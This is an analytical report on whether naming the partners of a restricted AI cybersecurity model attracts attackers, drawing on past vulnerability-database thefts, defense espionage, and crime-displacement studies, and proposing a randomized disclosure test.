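Microsoft discovered in early 2013 that a skilled hacking group had broken into its database of flaws in its own products. The records included critical, unfixed vulnerabilities in Windows. Five former employees said in Reuters' *Microsoft responded quietly after detecting secret database hack* (2017) that little more than a password protected the records. Microsoft told the public only that malicious software had infected "a small number of computers". Reuters revealed the database theft more than four years later.

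To find out whether the thieves had used the stolen records, Microsoft compared the dates of later attacks with the dates on which flaws had entered the database and been patched. Attackers had used some of the flaws, but Microsoft concluded that they could have learned of them elsewhere. Three of the five former employees thought the data were too limited to be conclusive. The study relied on automatic crash reports, and sophisticated attacks seldom cause crashes.

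The theft from Mozilla, the nonprofit that makes the Firefox browser, is much better documented. Mozilla tracks flaws in a system called Bugzilla, which is mostly public but hides sensitive security reports from ordinary users. An attacker got into the account of someone who could read those reports. That person had apparently used the same password on another website that was breached. The attacker had access from at least September 2014 and possibly a year earlier, according to Mozilla's *Improving Security for Bugzilla* (2015).

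The attacker opened 185 private reports, of which 53 described severe vulnerabilities. Firefox users already had fixes for 43 of these. Seven of the other ten were fixed within 36 days of the attacker reading them, and the last three took 131, 157 and 335 days.

Mozilla believes the attacker used one of the ten flaws. Someone exploited that flaw to collect private data from Firefox users who visited a Russian news site, and Mozilla fixed it on August 6, 2015. This is the clearest case of thieves using a stolen record against people who had nothing to do with the break-in. The harm would have been worse if more of the flaws had been unpatched. Only about a fifth of the severe flaws were unpatched, compared with nearly nine in ten of the open-source flaws of all severities that Anthropic had reported by November 2026.

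F5 makes BIG-IP, a family of products that manage and secure network traffic for large companies and governments. In October 2025, F5 disclosed that intruders had spent a long time in its systems and taken some of BIG-IP's source code, along with information about flaws it was still working on. According to CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief (October 2025)* (2025), F5 noticed the intruders on August 9 but waited about two months to tell the public, at the US government's request. When it disclosed the theft, F5 had seen no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws.

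That became less certain in March 2026. On the day F5 disclosed the theft, it had also published a BIG-IP flaw, CVE-2025-53521, which it thought could only disrupt a device's normal operation. In March, F5 said attackers could use the flaw to run their own code on the device, and the US government warned that they were already doing so. Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026) reports that the intruders at F5 had links to China and had been inside for at least 12 months.

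Miller-Osborn (2026), in *Cyber Intel Brief*, judged it highly likely that the flaw was connected to the theft. This is plausible because F5 must have known about the flaw shortly before publishing it, and the thieves were reading its records. They also had source code, which could have helped them see that the flaw was worse than F5 believed. But F5 hasn't said when the attacks began, and any skilled group could have studied the October patch and then attacked customers who were slow to install it.

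On at least one customer's device, the attackers had tampered with a tool that checks the system for changes. The tampering disappeared when the customer upgraded, so the attackers must have broken in before then. But the customer could have upgraded months after the patch came out, so this doesn't show that the attackers knew of the flaw before October.

All three thefts took a long time to become public. About a year passed between the first confirmed access to Bugzilla and Mozilla's announcement. The F5 intruders had been inside for at least a year, and the Microsoft theft stayed secret for more than four years. A theft of a Glasswing partner's records in April 2026 would not be public yet if it had followed any of these timetables.

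### The campaign against researchers

Some attackers have approached the people who find flaws instead of targeting the databases. Weidemann (2021), in *New campaign targeting security researchers*, described a campaign against people who looked for software vulnerabilities at various companies. Google attributed the campaign to a group backed by the North Korean government.

The attackers first built a reputation. They wrote about published flaws on a research blog and ran several fake Twitter accounts that promoted one another's work. One of their videos showed an exploit that only appeared to work. When viewers pointed this out, the attackers used another account to insist that the video was genuine.

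They then wrote to individual researchers and proposed working together. Anyone who agreed received a folder of programming files containing hidden malware. Other researchers were infected just by visiting the blog, even though their copies of Windows and the Chrome browser were up to date. Google didn't know how this worked, but an unpatched flaw seemed a likely explanation.

The campaign continued for years. Google's *Active North Korean campaign targeting security researchers* (2023) reports that attackers, probably the same ones, spent months talking to one researcher before sending a file that exploited a zero-day. They had also published a useful-looking tool for researchers that could secretly download and run other code.

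Google didn't say what the attackers wanted or whether they got it. Unpublished findings are an obvious possibility. Andrea Carcano, a co-founder of the security company Nozomi Networks, pointed out that researchers sometimes browse such sites on their work machines, which could expose their latest discoveries (Washington Examiner's *Google says North Korean hackers are targeting security researchers*). But the attackers may have wanted to breach the researchers' employers or learn what defenders knew.

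The attackers used a zero-day on security researchers, who are more likely than most people to notice one, and a zero-day loses most of its value once defenders notice it. Google found the one used in 2023, and the software's maker patched it that September. Whatever the attackers wanted from the researchers, they presumably expected it to be worth more than the zero-day.

### How the attackers knew where to look

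None of these attackers is known to have used a published list of people or companies that held unpatched flaws.

| Target | How attackers could have known it held unpatched flaws |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | It makes Windows, so it must keep records of Windows flaws |
| Mozilla | Bugzilla is mostly public, so outsiders can see who works on Firefox |
| F5 | It makes BIG-IP, so it must keep records of BIG-IP flaws |
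| Researchers | They discussed their work on social media |

The thefts from Microsoft and F5 support only the claim that holding such records makes an organization a more attractive target, and the Microsoft theft is weak evidence for it. The group that broke into Microsoft also broke into Apple, Facebook and Twitter at about the same time, so it may have come across the database after getting in for another reason. The F5 intruders took source code and vulnerability records from the systems where engineers developed BIG-IP, which looks more deliberate. But both companies would have attracted spies anyway, because their products run inside so many other organizations.

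The Mozilla theft is a better example. A privileged Bugzilla account has little use except for reading hidden reports, and the attacker had access to this one for nearly a year, possibly longer. The attacker could have picked a known Firefox developer and looked for that person's password among those stolen from other sites, or could have tried a large batch of stolen passwords on many sites and found that one worked on Bugzilla. Mozilla hasn't said which, so the case doesn't show that being publicly known as a developer put the account's owner at risk.

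The campaign against researchers comes closest to supporting the claim that publicity adds risk. A government would not use a zero-day on most private individuals, but the attackers used one on these researchers, probably because of their work. They contacted them through the same public accounts on which many researchers discuss that work. Publicity helped the attackers identify whom to approach and also gave them a way to make contact. A list of company names would not have given them that contact route.

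Even so, the evidence is limited. Google didn't compare these researchers with equally skilled ones who kept quiet about their work, and the attackers may have found some targets through private contacts. The campaign also involved publicity about people, while Anthropic published the names of organizations. An attacker who works this way can start from a partner's name, but it is more useful to know which of its employees use Mythos. Those employees may reveal that on LinkedIn, even if Anthropic has never named their employer.

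## Attacks on holders of export-controlled and defense technology

Spies already search sites like LinkedIn for people who work with military secrets and restricted technology. Foreign intelligence services have targeted the companies that hold these secrets and technology for decades, and the US government counts some of the attempts. That record is much longer than the one for Project Glasswing, a program that began in April 2026.

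Export controls are laws that require a company to get a license before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. They cover weapons, advanced chips and the machines that make those chips. In June 2026, the US government briefly applied them to Anthropic's newest models. A cleared contractor is a private company the government has approved to hold classified information.

Most of these companies are easy to identify. The US Defense Department publicly names the winners of its larger contracts. Individual export licenses are usually confidential, but listed companies tell investors which of their products need one. It is therefore hard to learn much about secrecy from these companies, because there are few hidden holders to compare with the known ones.

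### Counting suspicious contacts

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees America's cleared contractors, which must report suspicious contacts, such as an unexpected request for technical data or an odd job application. DCSA staff then pick out the reports that probably involve a foreign attempt to get protected information.

DCSA received nearly 24,000 reports in the 2021 fiscal year, according to HSToday. David Cattler, as the agency's director, later put the yearly total at over 32,000, with 3,000 to 4,000 considered serious, according to the US military's news service DVIDS. Another official, quoted in an article from Air University, the US Air Force's education center, said 4,000 or 5,000 out of 30,000 reports were credible. The total has therefore grown by about a third, but the officials' estimates of how many reports are serious or credible differ too much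 to show whether that number rose or fell.

In January, DCSA (2026) published its latest breakdown of foreign attempts to obtain technology. The most common method, used in 28 percent of attempts, was sending a résumé to a cleared company. Another 21 percent exploited experts, for example through paid consulting, and 16 percent exploited business dealings such as partnerships. Aeronautic systems and software were among the most sought-after technologies. Of the reported incidents, 43 percent came from East Asia and the Pacific.

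DCSA sees a shift from purely technical attacks toward approaches to people. That may be right, but the figures count only what employees noticed and reported, and a strange résumé is easier to notice than a skilled intruder copying files.

The total can also change because companies report a different share of suspicious contacts. If they went from reporting 45 percent to 60 percent, the total would rise by a third even if the number of contacts stayed the same. DCSA has started a campaign urging employees to report more, so the next total will probably rise whatever spies do.

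The biggest problem is the lack of a comparison group. Companies without clearances don't have to report to DCSA, so nobody knows how many such résumés reach an ordinary engineering firm. Comparing cleared companies with one another is also hard. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, found that DCSA's computer system lacks the tools to identify risks and regional trends easily, and that the agency carries out less than 40 percent of its required inspections.

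GAO's figures allow a rough baseline. DCSA carried out just over 4,600 security reviews in the 2025 fiscal year. If that was less than 40 percent of those required, more than 11,500 were due. Assuming one required review per facility, Cattler's figures imply about one serious report a year for every three or four cleared facilities. At that rate, Anthropic's roughly 200 partners would make 50 to 70 serious reports a year even if access to Mythos had attracted no attackers. The real baseline is probably higher, because one partner, Microsoft, is much larger than a typical cleared facility.

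### RSA and Lockheed Martin

RSA, the security division of the data storage company EMC, made login tokens called SecurID. Each token displayed a new code every 60 seconds. The user typed the code along with a password, so a thief who had only the password couldn't log in. About 40 million people used SecurID in 2011.

In March 2011, intruders copied information about RSA's tokens. RSA told customers in an open letter that the stolen information did not allow a successful direct attack on them but could weaken their protection against a broader one. In May, intruders broke into the network of Lockheed Martin, which makes fighter planes and spy satellites. Lockheed confirmed that the earlier theft was "a direct contributing factor", according to The Register's *Stolen RSA data used to hack defense contractor* (2011). It said it had caught the attack soon enough to protect important data, and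 it began replacing 45,000 tokens.

To use the RSA data, the attackers also had to work out which token belonged to which user and get that user's password. Officials told The New York Times that the attackers had pieced together the password of a contractor with access to Lockheed's system. The attackers therefore reached Lockheed through RSA and then through a Lockheed contractor.

RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, wrote in June that the thieves were most likely after defense secrets from the start, SC Magazine reported. This claim suited RSA because it reassured its bank customers that they weren't the real target, but other evidence supports it. Another defense contractor, L-3, reportedly warned its employees that hackers were using the stolen SecurID data against the company. The head of US Cyber Command, General Keith Alexander, blamed China for the theft at a Senate hearing, according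 to Breaking Defense (2012).

The RSA case looks like displacement onto a supplier. Lockheed's SecurID tokens had made stolen passwords much less useful, so the attackers went after RSA, which made the tokens. However, no public evidence shows that they had tried Lockheed first and failed. RSA was also a valuable target because a single theft could weaken the protection of every SecurID customer. Lockheed had only about 0.1 percent of the tokens, and many of the other users had no military secrets.

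Two months before the attack on Lockheed, Li (2011) noted in *RSA, the security division of EMC, gets hacked* that RSA's website had listed Lockheed as a customer. The listing probably made little difference, because anyone who tried to log in to Lockheed's network from outside would probably have seen a request for a SecurID code.

The Defense Department used the same tokens. Cyber Command oversaw the replacement of all of them and saw no related intrusions into the department's networks, according to *Statement of General Keith B. Alexander* (2012). Lockheed was still using its old tokens when the attackers arrived. The department had many other defenses, so the lack of intrusions doesn't prove that replacing the tokens stopped an attack, but it is what one would expect if replacing them made the stolen data useless.

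Attackers sometimes target both an organization and its supplier. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) describes a foreign intelligence service that tried to get into a restricted military network for data on an important project, and also tried to breach a contractor that provided a vital service to the project. A spy agency that works this way would not wait for an attack on a Glasswing partner to fail before trying the firm that sorts the partner's bug reports.

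### Chip technology before and after export controls

When a government bans the sale of a technology to a rival, theft becomes one of the few ways left to get it, so one would expect attacks on its makers to increase. Computer chips are a good test case because the United States sharply tightened its controls on chip sales to China in October 2022 and has tightened them several times since.

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. It was losing secrets well before 2022. According to Asia Times, it filed a lawsuit in California in 2018 accusing a former employee of stealing two million lines of code.

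In February 2023, ASML disclosed that another former employee, in China, had taken data about its technology, and that this might have broken export control rules. ASML didn't consider the theft material to its business. eeNews Europe pointed out that ASML did not say when the theft happened, so it could have come before or after the American rules of October 2022. It came before new Dutch rules, which ASML expected to take "many months", according to Export Compliance Daily (2023). The theft could still be connected to those rules, because a country that expects to lose access to a technology has a reason to collect what it can beforehand.

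Russia has benefited from similar leaks. In July 2025, a Dutch court sentenced a former ASML employee to three years in prison for sharing files from several chip companies with a person in Russia, as Bloomberg Law's *Ex-ASML Staffer Gets 3 Years in Jail for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2025) reports. The files contained information for setting up chip production lines. He denied wrongdoing and said he had kept the files for professional use, and the court found too little evidence that anyone had paid him, according to The Moscow Times (2025).

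All these cases involved current or former employees, who didn't need a public list to find a company with chip secrets. The ASML cases therefore show that the technology is worth stealing, but not whether publicity attracts thieves.

The evidence from Taiwan is better suited to the question of timing, because one company watched the industry before and after an apparent increase. The email security company behind Proofpoint's *Phish and Chips* had directly seen only sporadic attacks on the chip sector until March 2025. Over the next four months, it saw three groups working for the Chinese state send deceptive emails to Taiwanese chip companies and people who follow them:

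- One group posed as a graduate student looking for work and wrote to recruitment staff from hijacked university accounts.
- Another invented an investment firm to approach bank analysts who specialize in Taiwan's chip industry.
- The third sent fake login warnings to a chip company that it had already targeted in November 2024.

A Proofpoint researcher told reporters that attackers had gone after organizations the company had never seen targeted (Tech Wire Asia, 2025). The attackers' search had spread as far as the bank analysts, who probably know a lot about chipmakers' business but don't hold their designs.

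Proofpoint thinks export controls strengthened China's existing interest in chips. The timing fits this only loosely. The increase Proofpoint saw came more than two years after the controls of October 2022, too late to be an immediate response to them. The United States tightened its rules again in December 2024, much closer to the increase, but the attackers could also have been responding to something else.

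The increase is also less striking than it sounds, because Proofpoint had already seen two groups target Taiwan's chip companies in October and November 2024. If the normal rate was two groups every five months, there would be a 22 percent chance of seeing three or more between March and June even if nothing had changed. If the normal rate was two groups a year, the chance would be 3 percent. Both calculations assume that the groups act independently, but they may take orders from the same government.

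Proofpoint mainly sees attacks that arrive by email. It notes that many established Chinese groups have turned to breaking in through network equipment, while new groups that rely on email have appeared. The jump could partly reflect this change in methods. But Proofpoint describes attacks on governments and defense companies as consistent over the same years, so a general rise in malicious email probably isn't the whole explanation.

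Chinese spying on chipmakers started before the 2022 export controls, and the controls may have increased it. Restricting an AI model could likewise increase spying on the partners who have access to it, whether or not their names are public.

### Recruiters looking for access

On June 3, 2026, the domestic security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence as the Five Eyes, issued a joint warning about fake recruiters. They called the notice unprecedented, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, ‘Five Eyes’ Allies Warn of LinkedIn China Spying Threat* (2026). The warning is the closest parallel to naming the partners in an early-access program, because it concerns people who make their own access public.

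Five Eyes' *Safeguarding Our Secrets* describes how Chinese military intelligence officers pretend to work for consultancies, think tanks or recruitment firms. The officers advertise jobs on LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork and rank the résumés they receive by how likely each applicant is to have sensitive information. An applicant first writes a trial report on a subject such as international trade. The recruiter then says the client needs more privileged information and usually moves the conversation to an encrypted app. Applicants earn a few hundred to several thousand dollars per report.

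This ranking uses résumés from people who answered an advertisement, so it doesn't show that spies found these people through public profiles. But Mike Burgess, the head of ASIO, Australia's domestic security agency, says spies also "routinely and relentlessly trawl professional networking sites" to find people with access. Together, these accounts are the best evidence so far that intelligence services use public statements about access to choose targets.

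Other kinds of publicity may have the same effect. Reporters at the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) began receiving suspicious messages after publishing an investigation into China's repression of critics abroad, according to ICIJ's *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists*. One man offered $300 for an article. When he moved the conversation to WhatsApp, his account showed a Hong Kong phone number and a different name. The timing suggests the investigation drew the recruiters' attention, though nobody knows whether these reporters received more such messages than colleagues covering other subjects.

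ASIO advises people with security clearances to be discreet about their access and about their work on social media. The Five Eyes agencies also ask anyone who receives a suspicious offer to report it to their organization's security office. ASIO has checked several times whether Australians follow the advice. iStart's *Spy boss*, The Canberra Times and AAP reported these results:

| Year | What Australians' profiles revealed | Where ASIO looked |
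|---|---|---|
| 2021 | More than 22,000 announced access to classified information | Professional networking sites |
| 2023 | Nearly 16,000 declared a clearance, and 1,000 more revealed intelligence work | The best-known professional networking sites |
| 2024 | 14,000 mentioned a clearance or intelligence work | One site |
| 2025 | Nearly 2,500 mentioned a clearance, and more than 35,000 indicated access to sensitive information | One site |

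The number fell by about a quarter between 2021 and 2023, so the warnings may have worked a little. The later figures use different categories and aren't comparable. A comparison would show Australians becoming much more careful or much less careful, depending on which 2025 figure is used.

Even a clear fall would show only that people had edited their profiles, not that spies approached fewer of them. None of the agencies appears to have published how often spies contact people who advertise their access, compared with similar people who don't.

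Researchers could test whether mentioning a clearance attracts more suspicious recruiters by creating pairs of fake profiles that differ only in that detail. If such recruiters contacted 5 percent of the profiles without a clearance in a year and 10 percent of those with one, about 430 pairs would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The networking site would have to agree to host the fake profiles. The same test would work for restricted AI models, with one profile in each pair mentioning experience with Mythos instead of a clearance.

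Discretion may also protect the person but not the secret. If an engineer removes her clearance from her profile, a recruiter may contact a colleague on the same project who still lists his. Similarly, a Glasswing partner would gain little if most employees kept quiet about their access to Mythos but a few mentioned it on LinkedIn.

Exposing the recruiters doesn't necessarily stop them either. ASIO confronted the leader of one foreign team that recruited Australians online, but the team kept operating, according to a Lowy Institute article. Burgess called this kind of spying low-cost and low-risk. A recruiter can write to hundreds of people for almost nothing, so he loses little when most of them ignore him.

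### Stolen designs and stolen logins

Stolen defense and chip secrets usually take longer to use than stolen access to an AI model. Someone who steals the plans for a chip production line still needs the machines, the materials and engineers who can run the line, which can take years to assemble. A stolen Mythos login works immediately, but only until Anthropic shuts it down. The stolen RSA data was more like a login, because attackers used it within about two months and replacing the tokens made it worthless.

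This probably affects how attackers would carry out the theft. Patiently recruiting an insider makes sense when the secret will stay useful for a decade. In June, Anthropic expected rivals to catch up with Mythos within a year, so a spy who spent most of a year winning over a partner's employee might get in just as rivals caught up. An attacker who wants access to the model would do better to steal a password. The large share of résumés and consulting offers in DCSA's reports may therefore be a poor guide to what Glasswing partners should expect.

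Slowly recruiting an employee would make more sense for getting a partner's bug records, since the employee could keep supplying new ones as the model found more flaws.

More kinds of attackers could also use a stolen login to a restricted AI model than could use stolen export-controlled technology. Many criminals could use a model that finds ways into other people's networks, but very few could do anything with ASML's code except sell it to a state or a large company. The defense record consists mostly of state spying, so it provides little evidence of how criminals would respond to a list of early-access partners.

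A stolen login is also easier to detect than a stolen design. A company may never learn that someone copied its designs, but every request to Mythos passes through computers that Anthropic or a cloud provider runs. Anthropic could therefore count stolen accounts more reliably than DCSA can count stolen designs, although it might still miss a thief who carefully imitated the real user.

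## Crime studies of visible and hidden protection

Even a complete count of stolen Mythos logins wouldn't show whether publicity had drawn the thieves. Economists have had better chances to answer this kind of question about ordinary crime, because companies and newspapers have sometimes revealed, in one place but not in another, who was protected. The economists studied cars and houses, so their results apply only partly to AI partners.

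### Trackers that thieves couldn't see

Lojack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on remotely and follow the signal. They recover 95 percent of stolen cars that have Lojack, compared with roughly 60 percent of all stolen cars, according to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997). Nothing on the outside of a car shows that it has a transmitter, so thieves can't choose to avoid the cars that do.

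Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied whether the trackers also protected cars that didn't have them. They found that when Lojack arrived, car theft fell sharply in central cities and less in the rest of the state, while other crimes changed little. Every three devices installed in a central city prevented about one theft a year. Owners who bought the device got less than a tenth of the total benefit, and others who parked nearby got the rest.

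A few hidden trackers can have a large effect because professional thieves steal many cars. *Lojack*, a set of lecture slides on the study, gives the example of a gang that steals 50 cars a year in a city where 3 percent of cars have a tracker. The gang has a 78 percent chance of stealing at least one tracked car, and a 95 percent chance if it steals 100 cars. A single tracked car can lead the police to the workshop where the gang takes cars apart. In Los Angeles, Lojack trackers led to the breakup of 53 such workshops.

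The size of the effect is less certain. The data covered 57 large cities from 1981 to 1994, when crime was changing quickly. Car theft fell by 50 percent in Boston and almost 20 percent in Los Angeles after Lojack arrived, but these figures include the effects of everything else that changed. The cities that got Lojack also had about 18 car thefts a year per 1,000 residents, compared with an average of 12 across all the cities. Unusually high rates often fall on their own. Ayres and Levitt used data on policing, age and the local economy, which reduced this problem but couldn't remove it.

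By a rough calculation, putting trackers in 2 percent of cars would cut theft by about 19 percent. This assumes that one of these cities has one car for every two residents, so thieves take 36 of every 1,000 cars a year, and that every three trackers prevent one theft. A later paper on Lojack in Mexico cites the same study for a 60 percent fall at the same coverage. Part of the gap may arise because the first few trackers prevent many more thefts than later ones do.

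### Car models that thieves knew to avoid

*Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) studies the introduction of Lojack in Mexico. Ford agreed to install Lojack in certain new models, first only in the state of Jalisco, in 2001, and later also in three states in and around Mexico City. The device was still hidden, but Ford dealers advertised which models had it. Thieves therefore knew which cars to avoid and that the same models were unprotected in other states.

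Gonzalez-Navarro used insurers' records of thefts from 1999 to 2004. He compared each group of cars with its own past, allowing for local trends. Thieves might have moved to the other states, so he didn't treat those states as an unaffected comparison group. The ranges in the table are 95 percent intervals calculated from his standard errors.

| Cars | Thefts a year before | Estimated change | Range |
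|---|---|---|---|
| Lojack models in Lojack states | 247 | −119 | −123 to −115 |
| Same models in other states | 42 | +22 | +12 to +32 |
| Other models in Lojack states | 3,873 | −298 | −761 to +165 |
| Other models in other states | 824 | +42 | −54 to +138 |

Thefts of the protected cars fell by 48 percent. About 18 percent of that reduction reappeared as thefts of the same models in states without Lojack. Most of these thefts moved to nearby states, where the risk to those models more than doubled. Gonzalez-Navarro attributes this to thieves supplying a market for parts, who needed a particular model and not just any nearby car.

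The true share of displaced thefts could be much higher than 18 percent. The Lojack states had so many cars of other models that 119 extra thefts among them, enough to cancel the whole benefit, would still be within the range in the table. The first two ranges are also probably too narrow, because only four states had the program and thefts within a state tend to rise and fall together. A second method, using distant states for comparison, found a somewhat smaller fall of about 43 percent for the protected cars and the same percentage rise as the first method for those models elsewhere.

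The Mexican program also included a small test of partial secrecy. After the first year, owners had to pay about $100 a year to keep the tracking service, and only 60 percent did. Thieves couldn't tell who had paid. The reduction in theft was 51 percent in the first year and 44 percent in the second, so the unprotected 40 percent still seem to have benefited from looking like the rest. (Some thieves may not have known that the service could lapse.)

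The American and Mexican studies together suggest that hidden protection helps the neighbors, while advertised protection can push crime onto them. But the two programs also differed in country, period and coverage, so publicity may not explain all of the contrast.

### Lists of people with handgun permits

In December 2008, a Memphis newspaper, the Commercial Appeal, put a searchable list of Tennessee's handgun-carry permit holders online. It showed names and zip codes but not street addresses. The page got about five views a day until February 2009, when a shooting at a shopping center and a campaign by gun-rights groups drew attention to it. It got almost 590,000 views that month.

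The National Rifle Association argued that the list would lead burglars to gun owners' homes, which was a reasonable fear because guns are valuable and easy to carry. The newspaper replied that burglars would rather avoid a house where someone might shoot them. If the newspaper was right, people who weren't on the list had more reason to worry.

*Guns, Privacy, and Crime* (Acquisti and Tucker, 2022) compared burglaries in 54 zip codes in the 15 weeks before the publicity and the 15 weeks after. It divided the zip codes into thirds by number of permits.

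| Permits in the area | Change in burglaries per area per week | Compared with the middle third |
|---|---|---|
| Most | −3.5 | −1.9 |
| Middle | −1.6 | |
| Fewest | −0.2 | +1.4 |

Burglary fell most in areas with many permits and hardly changed in areas with few. Acquisti and Tucker conclude that the list deterred burglars from areas with many permits and moved some of them to areas with few, where burglary would otherwise have fallen too. The 95 percent ranges are wide. Relative to areas in the middle, they run from 0.7 to 3.2 fewer burglaries a week in the areas with the most permits, and from 0.4 to 2.5 more in the areas with the fewest.

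Several checks support their interpretation. Permits too new to appear on the list had no clear connection with burglary. Jackson and St. Louis, two comparable cities outside Tennessee, showed no similar pattern. The pattern was also absent in Memphis for assaults and shootings, which criminals are less likely to plan.

But the estimates depend on whether the change in burglaries is measured in number or in percent. The areas with the most permits averaged 9.7 burglaries a week, compared with 4.2 across all areas. If burglary fell by the same percentage everywhere after a peak at Christmas, the number would fall most in those areas even if no burglar had seen the list. One of Acquisti and Tucker's own checks models proportional change. It gives a fall of about 10 percent in the areas with the most permits and a rise of about 20 percent in those with the fewest, both relative to the middle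 third, but neither is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Another check, using logarithms, gives clearer results in the same directions. The increase in low-permit areas is more consistent across the checks than the decrease in high-permit areas.

The most useful question for AI partners is whether burglars targeted homes to steal guns. Acquisti and Tucker found no increase in gun thefts in areas with many permits, but their data include only about 47 gun thefts across all areas and weeks. The range around their estimate includes an increase of 0.04 gun thefts per area per week, more than the overall average of 0.03, so the study can't rule out that the list more than doubled gun theft in those areas. The list also left out addresses, which made it harder to target a particular gun owner.

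In *Does the disclosure of gun ownership affect crime?*, Tannenbaum (2020) studied the sudden publication of the name and address of every handgun-permit holder in two New York counties. Tannenbaum found little evidence that publication deterred crime against the permit holders or their neighbors. Permit holders already had more crime at their homes before publication, so someone who looked only at the months afterward could have wrongly blamed the list. Someone could easily make the same mistake with Glasswing's partners, who were frequent targets long before April.

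Local people seem to have noticed the New York list. Seiler and Yang found in *Gun-ownership disclosure and localized home prices* that each additional permit holder within a tenth of a mile lowered a house's price by about 1 percent after the disclosure. Burglars may have been less attentive to the list than home buyers, or may have seen it and not cared.

In July 2012, a North Carolina television station published the number of concealed-carry permits on each street in 22 of the state's 100 counties. *The Effect of Access to Concealed Carry Permit Data* (Dwinell, 2019), a master's thesis, compared crime in those counties with crime in the other 78. It found no significant change in property or violent crime, and no movement of crime between areas with many permits and areas with few. Applications for new permits rose by about 18 percent in the 22 counties, so the published data may have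 affected residents more than criminals.

The three lists differed in how precisely they identified people, but the more precise lists didn't consistently have larger effects. The Memphis list gave only a zip code and seems to have moved some burglaries, while the New York list gave an exact address and had little visible effect. Unusually heavy publicity in Memphis could explain the result there, or it could be partly due to how the study measured burglary.

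### How often crime moves

Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder or riskier. The evaluations included 574 checks for effects on other places, times, targets or types of crime. They found signs of displacement in 26 percent of the checks and signs that the benefit had spread beyond the protected targets in 27 percent.

The 26 percent is the share of checks that found any sign of movement, so it does not mean that a quarter of the prevented crimes moved. The 18 percent in Mexico, by contrast, is a share of the thefts prevented. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, and recommends treating the figures as a general guide. Each evaluation contributed between five and six checks on average, so the 574 results aren't independent.

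These results suggest that protecting partners need not push an equal number of attacks onto outsiders. They are less informative about how far hackers would move. Many burglars work near home, and the extra car thefts in Mexico were mostly in nearby states, but a hacker can attack a company on another continent almost as easily as one next door. The hacker still has to learn how the new target's network is set up, which may take weeks.

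Disclosures about cyber insurance or security spending could provide a closer comparison than cars and guns. Criminals may take insurance as a sign that a company can pay a ransom, and heavy security spending as a sign of strong defenses or of something valuable to defend. Companies with the most to lose probably buy more insurance and spend more on security, so comparing attacks on companies that disclose with attacks on those that don't would not be enough. An adequate study would need something like the Memphis list, such as a rule that suddenly made some companies reveal insurance they already had while similar companies kept theirs private.

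### From burglars to state hackers

Hidden trackers also protected cars without them, because thieves feared stealing a car that had one. Secret access to Mythos could have the opposite effect, because a spy may want the access itself, while a car thief has no use for the tracker. If attackers know that a few unnamed water companies have Mythos, they might search every water company for it. The American tracker result is therefore a good guide to secret defenses, such as better monitoring, but a poor guide to secret access. Gun permits are a closer match, because a gun is both a threat to a burglar and something to steal, but there is too little data on stolen guns to tell which matters more.

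State hackers also have less to fear than car thieves and burglars. Police made arrests three times as often when a stolen car had Lojack, and a burglar in an armed household may be shot. A hacker who works for a foreign government and stays in their own country risks neither arrest nor being shot. If caught, they mainly lose a zero-day or a foothold in the network, which they would want to avoid but which probably deters them less than prison would. Publicity about a partner's strong defenses should therefore deter state hackers less than similar publicity would deter burglars.

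Spies are also more likely than burglars to use a list. Acquisti and Tucker expected the Memphis list to affect mainly a minority of professional burglars, because most offenders plan little. Intelligence services already search professional networking sites for people with access to secrets. So the lack of an effect in New York and North Carolina is only weak evidence that a list of AI partners would have no effect.

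The Mexican result seems more likely to apply to early-access programs. Thieves who needed a particular car model looked for unprotected ones elsewhere. Similarly, a spy who wants only program material would move to a weaker partner or a contractor, not to an outsider.

### A test with named and unnamed partners

A direct test would compare the change in attacks on partners after they were named with the change over the same months at similar partners that stayed unnamed. Both groups would have the same kind of access throughout, so access couldn't explain a difference. The groups should match in size, industry, country and earlier attacks. The eleven companies named in April are a poor choice because few of the other partners resemble Apple or Microsoft, and because the public learned the eleven names and what Mythos could do on the same day. Organizations that joined in June and were named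 months later would be better.

The study should count only attempts to steal program material, because ordinary fraud and ransomware would hide the effect. Investigators should classify each incident without knowing whether the partner had been named, because they might otherwise look harder for a link to Mythos at partners that had been.

Researchers would have to decide in advance whether to compare numbers or percentages, because the choice can make an effect appear, as it may have done in Memphis. Suppose attempts rise from 40 to 60 at named partners and from 10 to 15 at unnamed ones. The increase is larger by 15 attempts at the named partners, but attempts rose by 50 percent in both groups, so publicity may have had no effect.

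Displacement could also distort the result. If naming partners shifts five attacks from the unnamed group to the named group, the difference between the groups grows by ten even though the total hasn't changed. The study should therefore also follow similar organizations without access and compare each group with its own past, as Gonzalez-Navarro did.

Matching can't remove every difference between companies that want publicity and companies that avoid it. A fairer method would be to take partners that have agreed to be named, announce a random half now, and announce the rest six months later. With 100 partners in each half and an average of one serious attempt per partner every two years, one would expect about 25 attempts in the unnamed half during those six months. If naming doubled the rate, the study would have about an 84 percent chance of detecting the increase. If naming raised the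 rate by half, the chance would be only about 35 percent. With eleven partners in each half, the chance of detecting even a doubling would be less than 10 percent.

The dates of media coverage matter as well as the date of the announcement. The Memphis list was online for two months before it became well known, and the estimated effects were larger after that. If a developer adds a name to a web page that nobody reads, six months without an attack wouldn't show that the name is safe to publish.

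## How access tiers should be designed

Developers have to choose partners and set access terms without waiting for the results of such a test. The terms affect how much an attacker could gain from a break-in at a partner and how likely the break-in is to succeed.

### The 2025 proposal

A 2025 proposal for differential access in cybersecurity describes three approaches, which get stricter as models get more dangerous. With a low-risk model, the developer promotes access, for example by releasing the model openly or offering defenders money to adopt it. With a medium-risk model, the developer manages access by checking users' identities and controlling what each user can do. With the most dangerous models, the developer denies access by default and admits only a few defenders, whom it vets thoroughly and monitors continuously. At the extreme, only the developer and governments could use the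 model.

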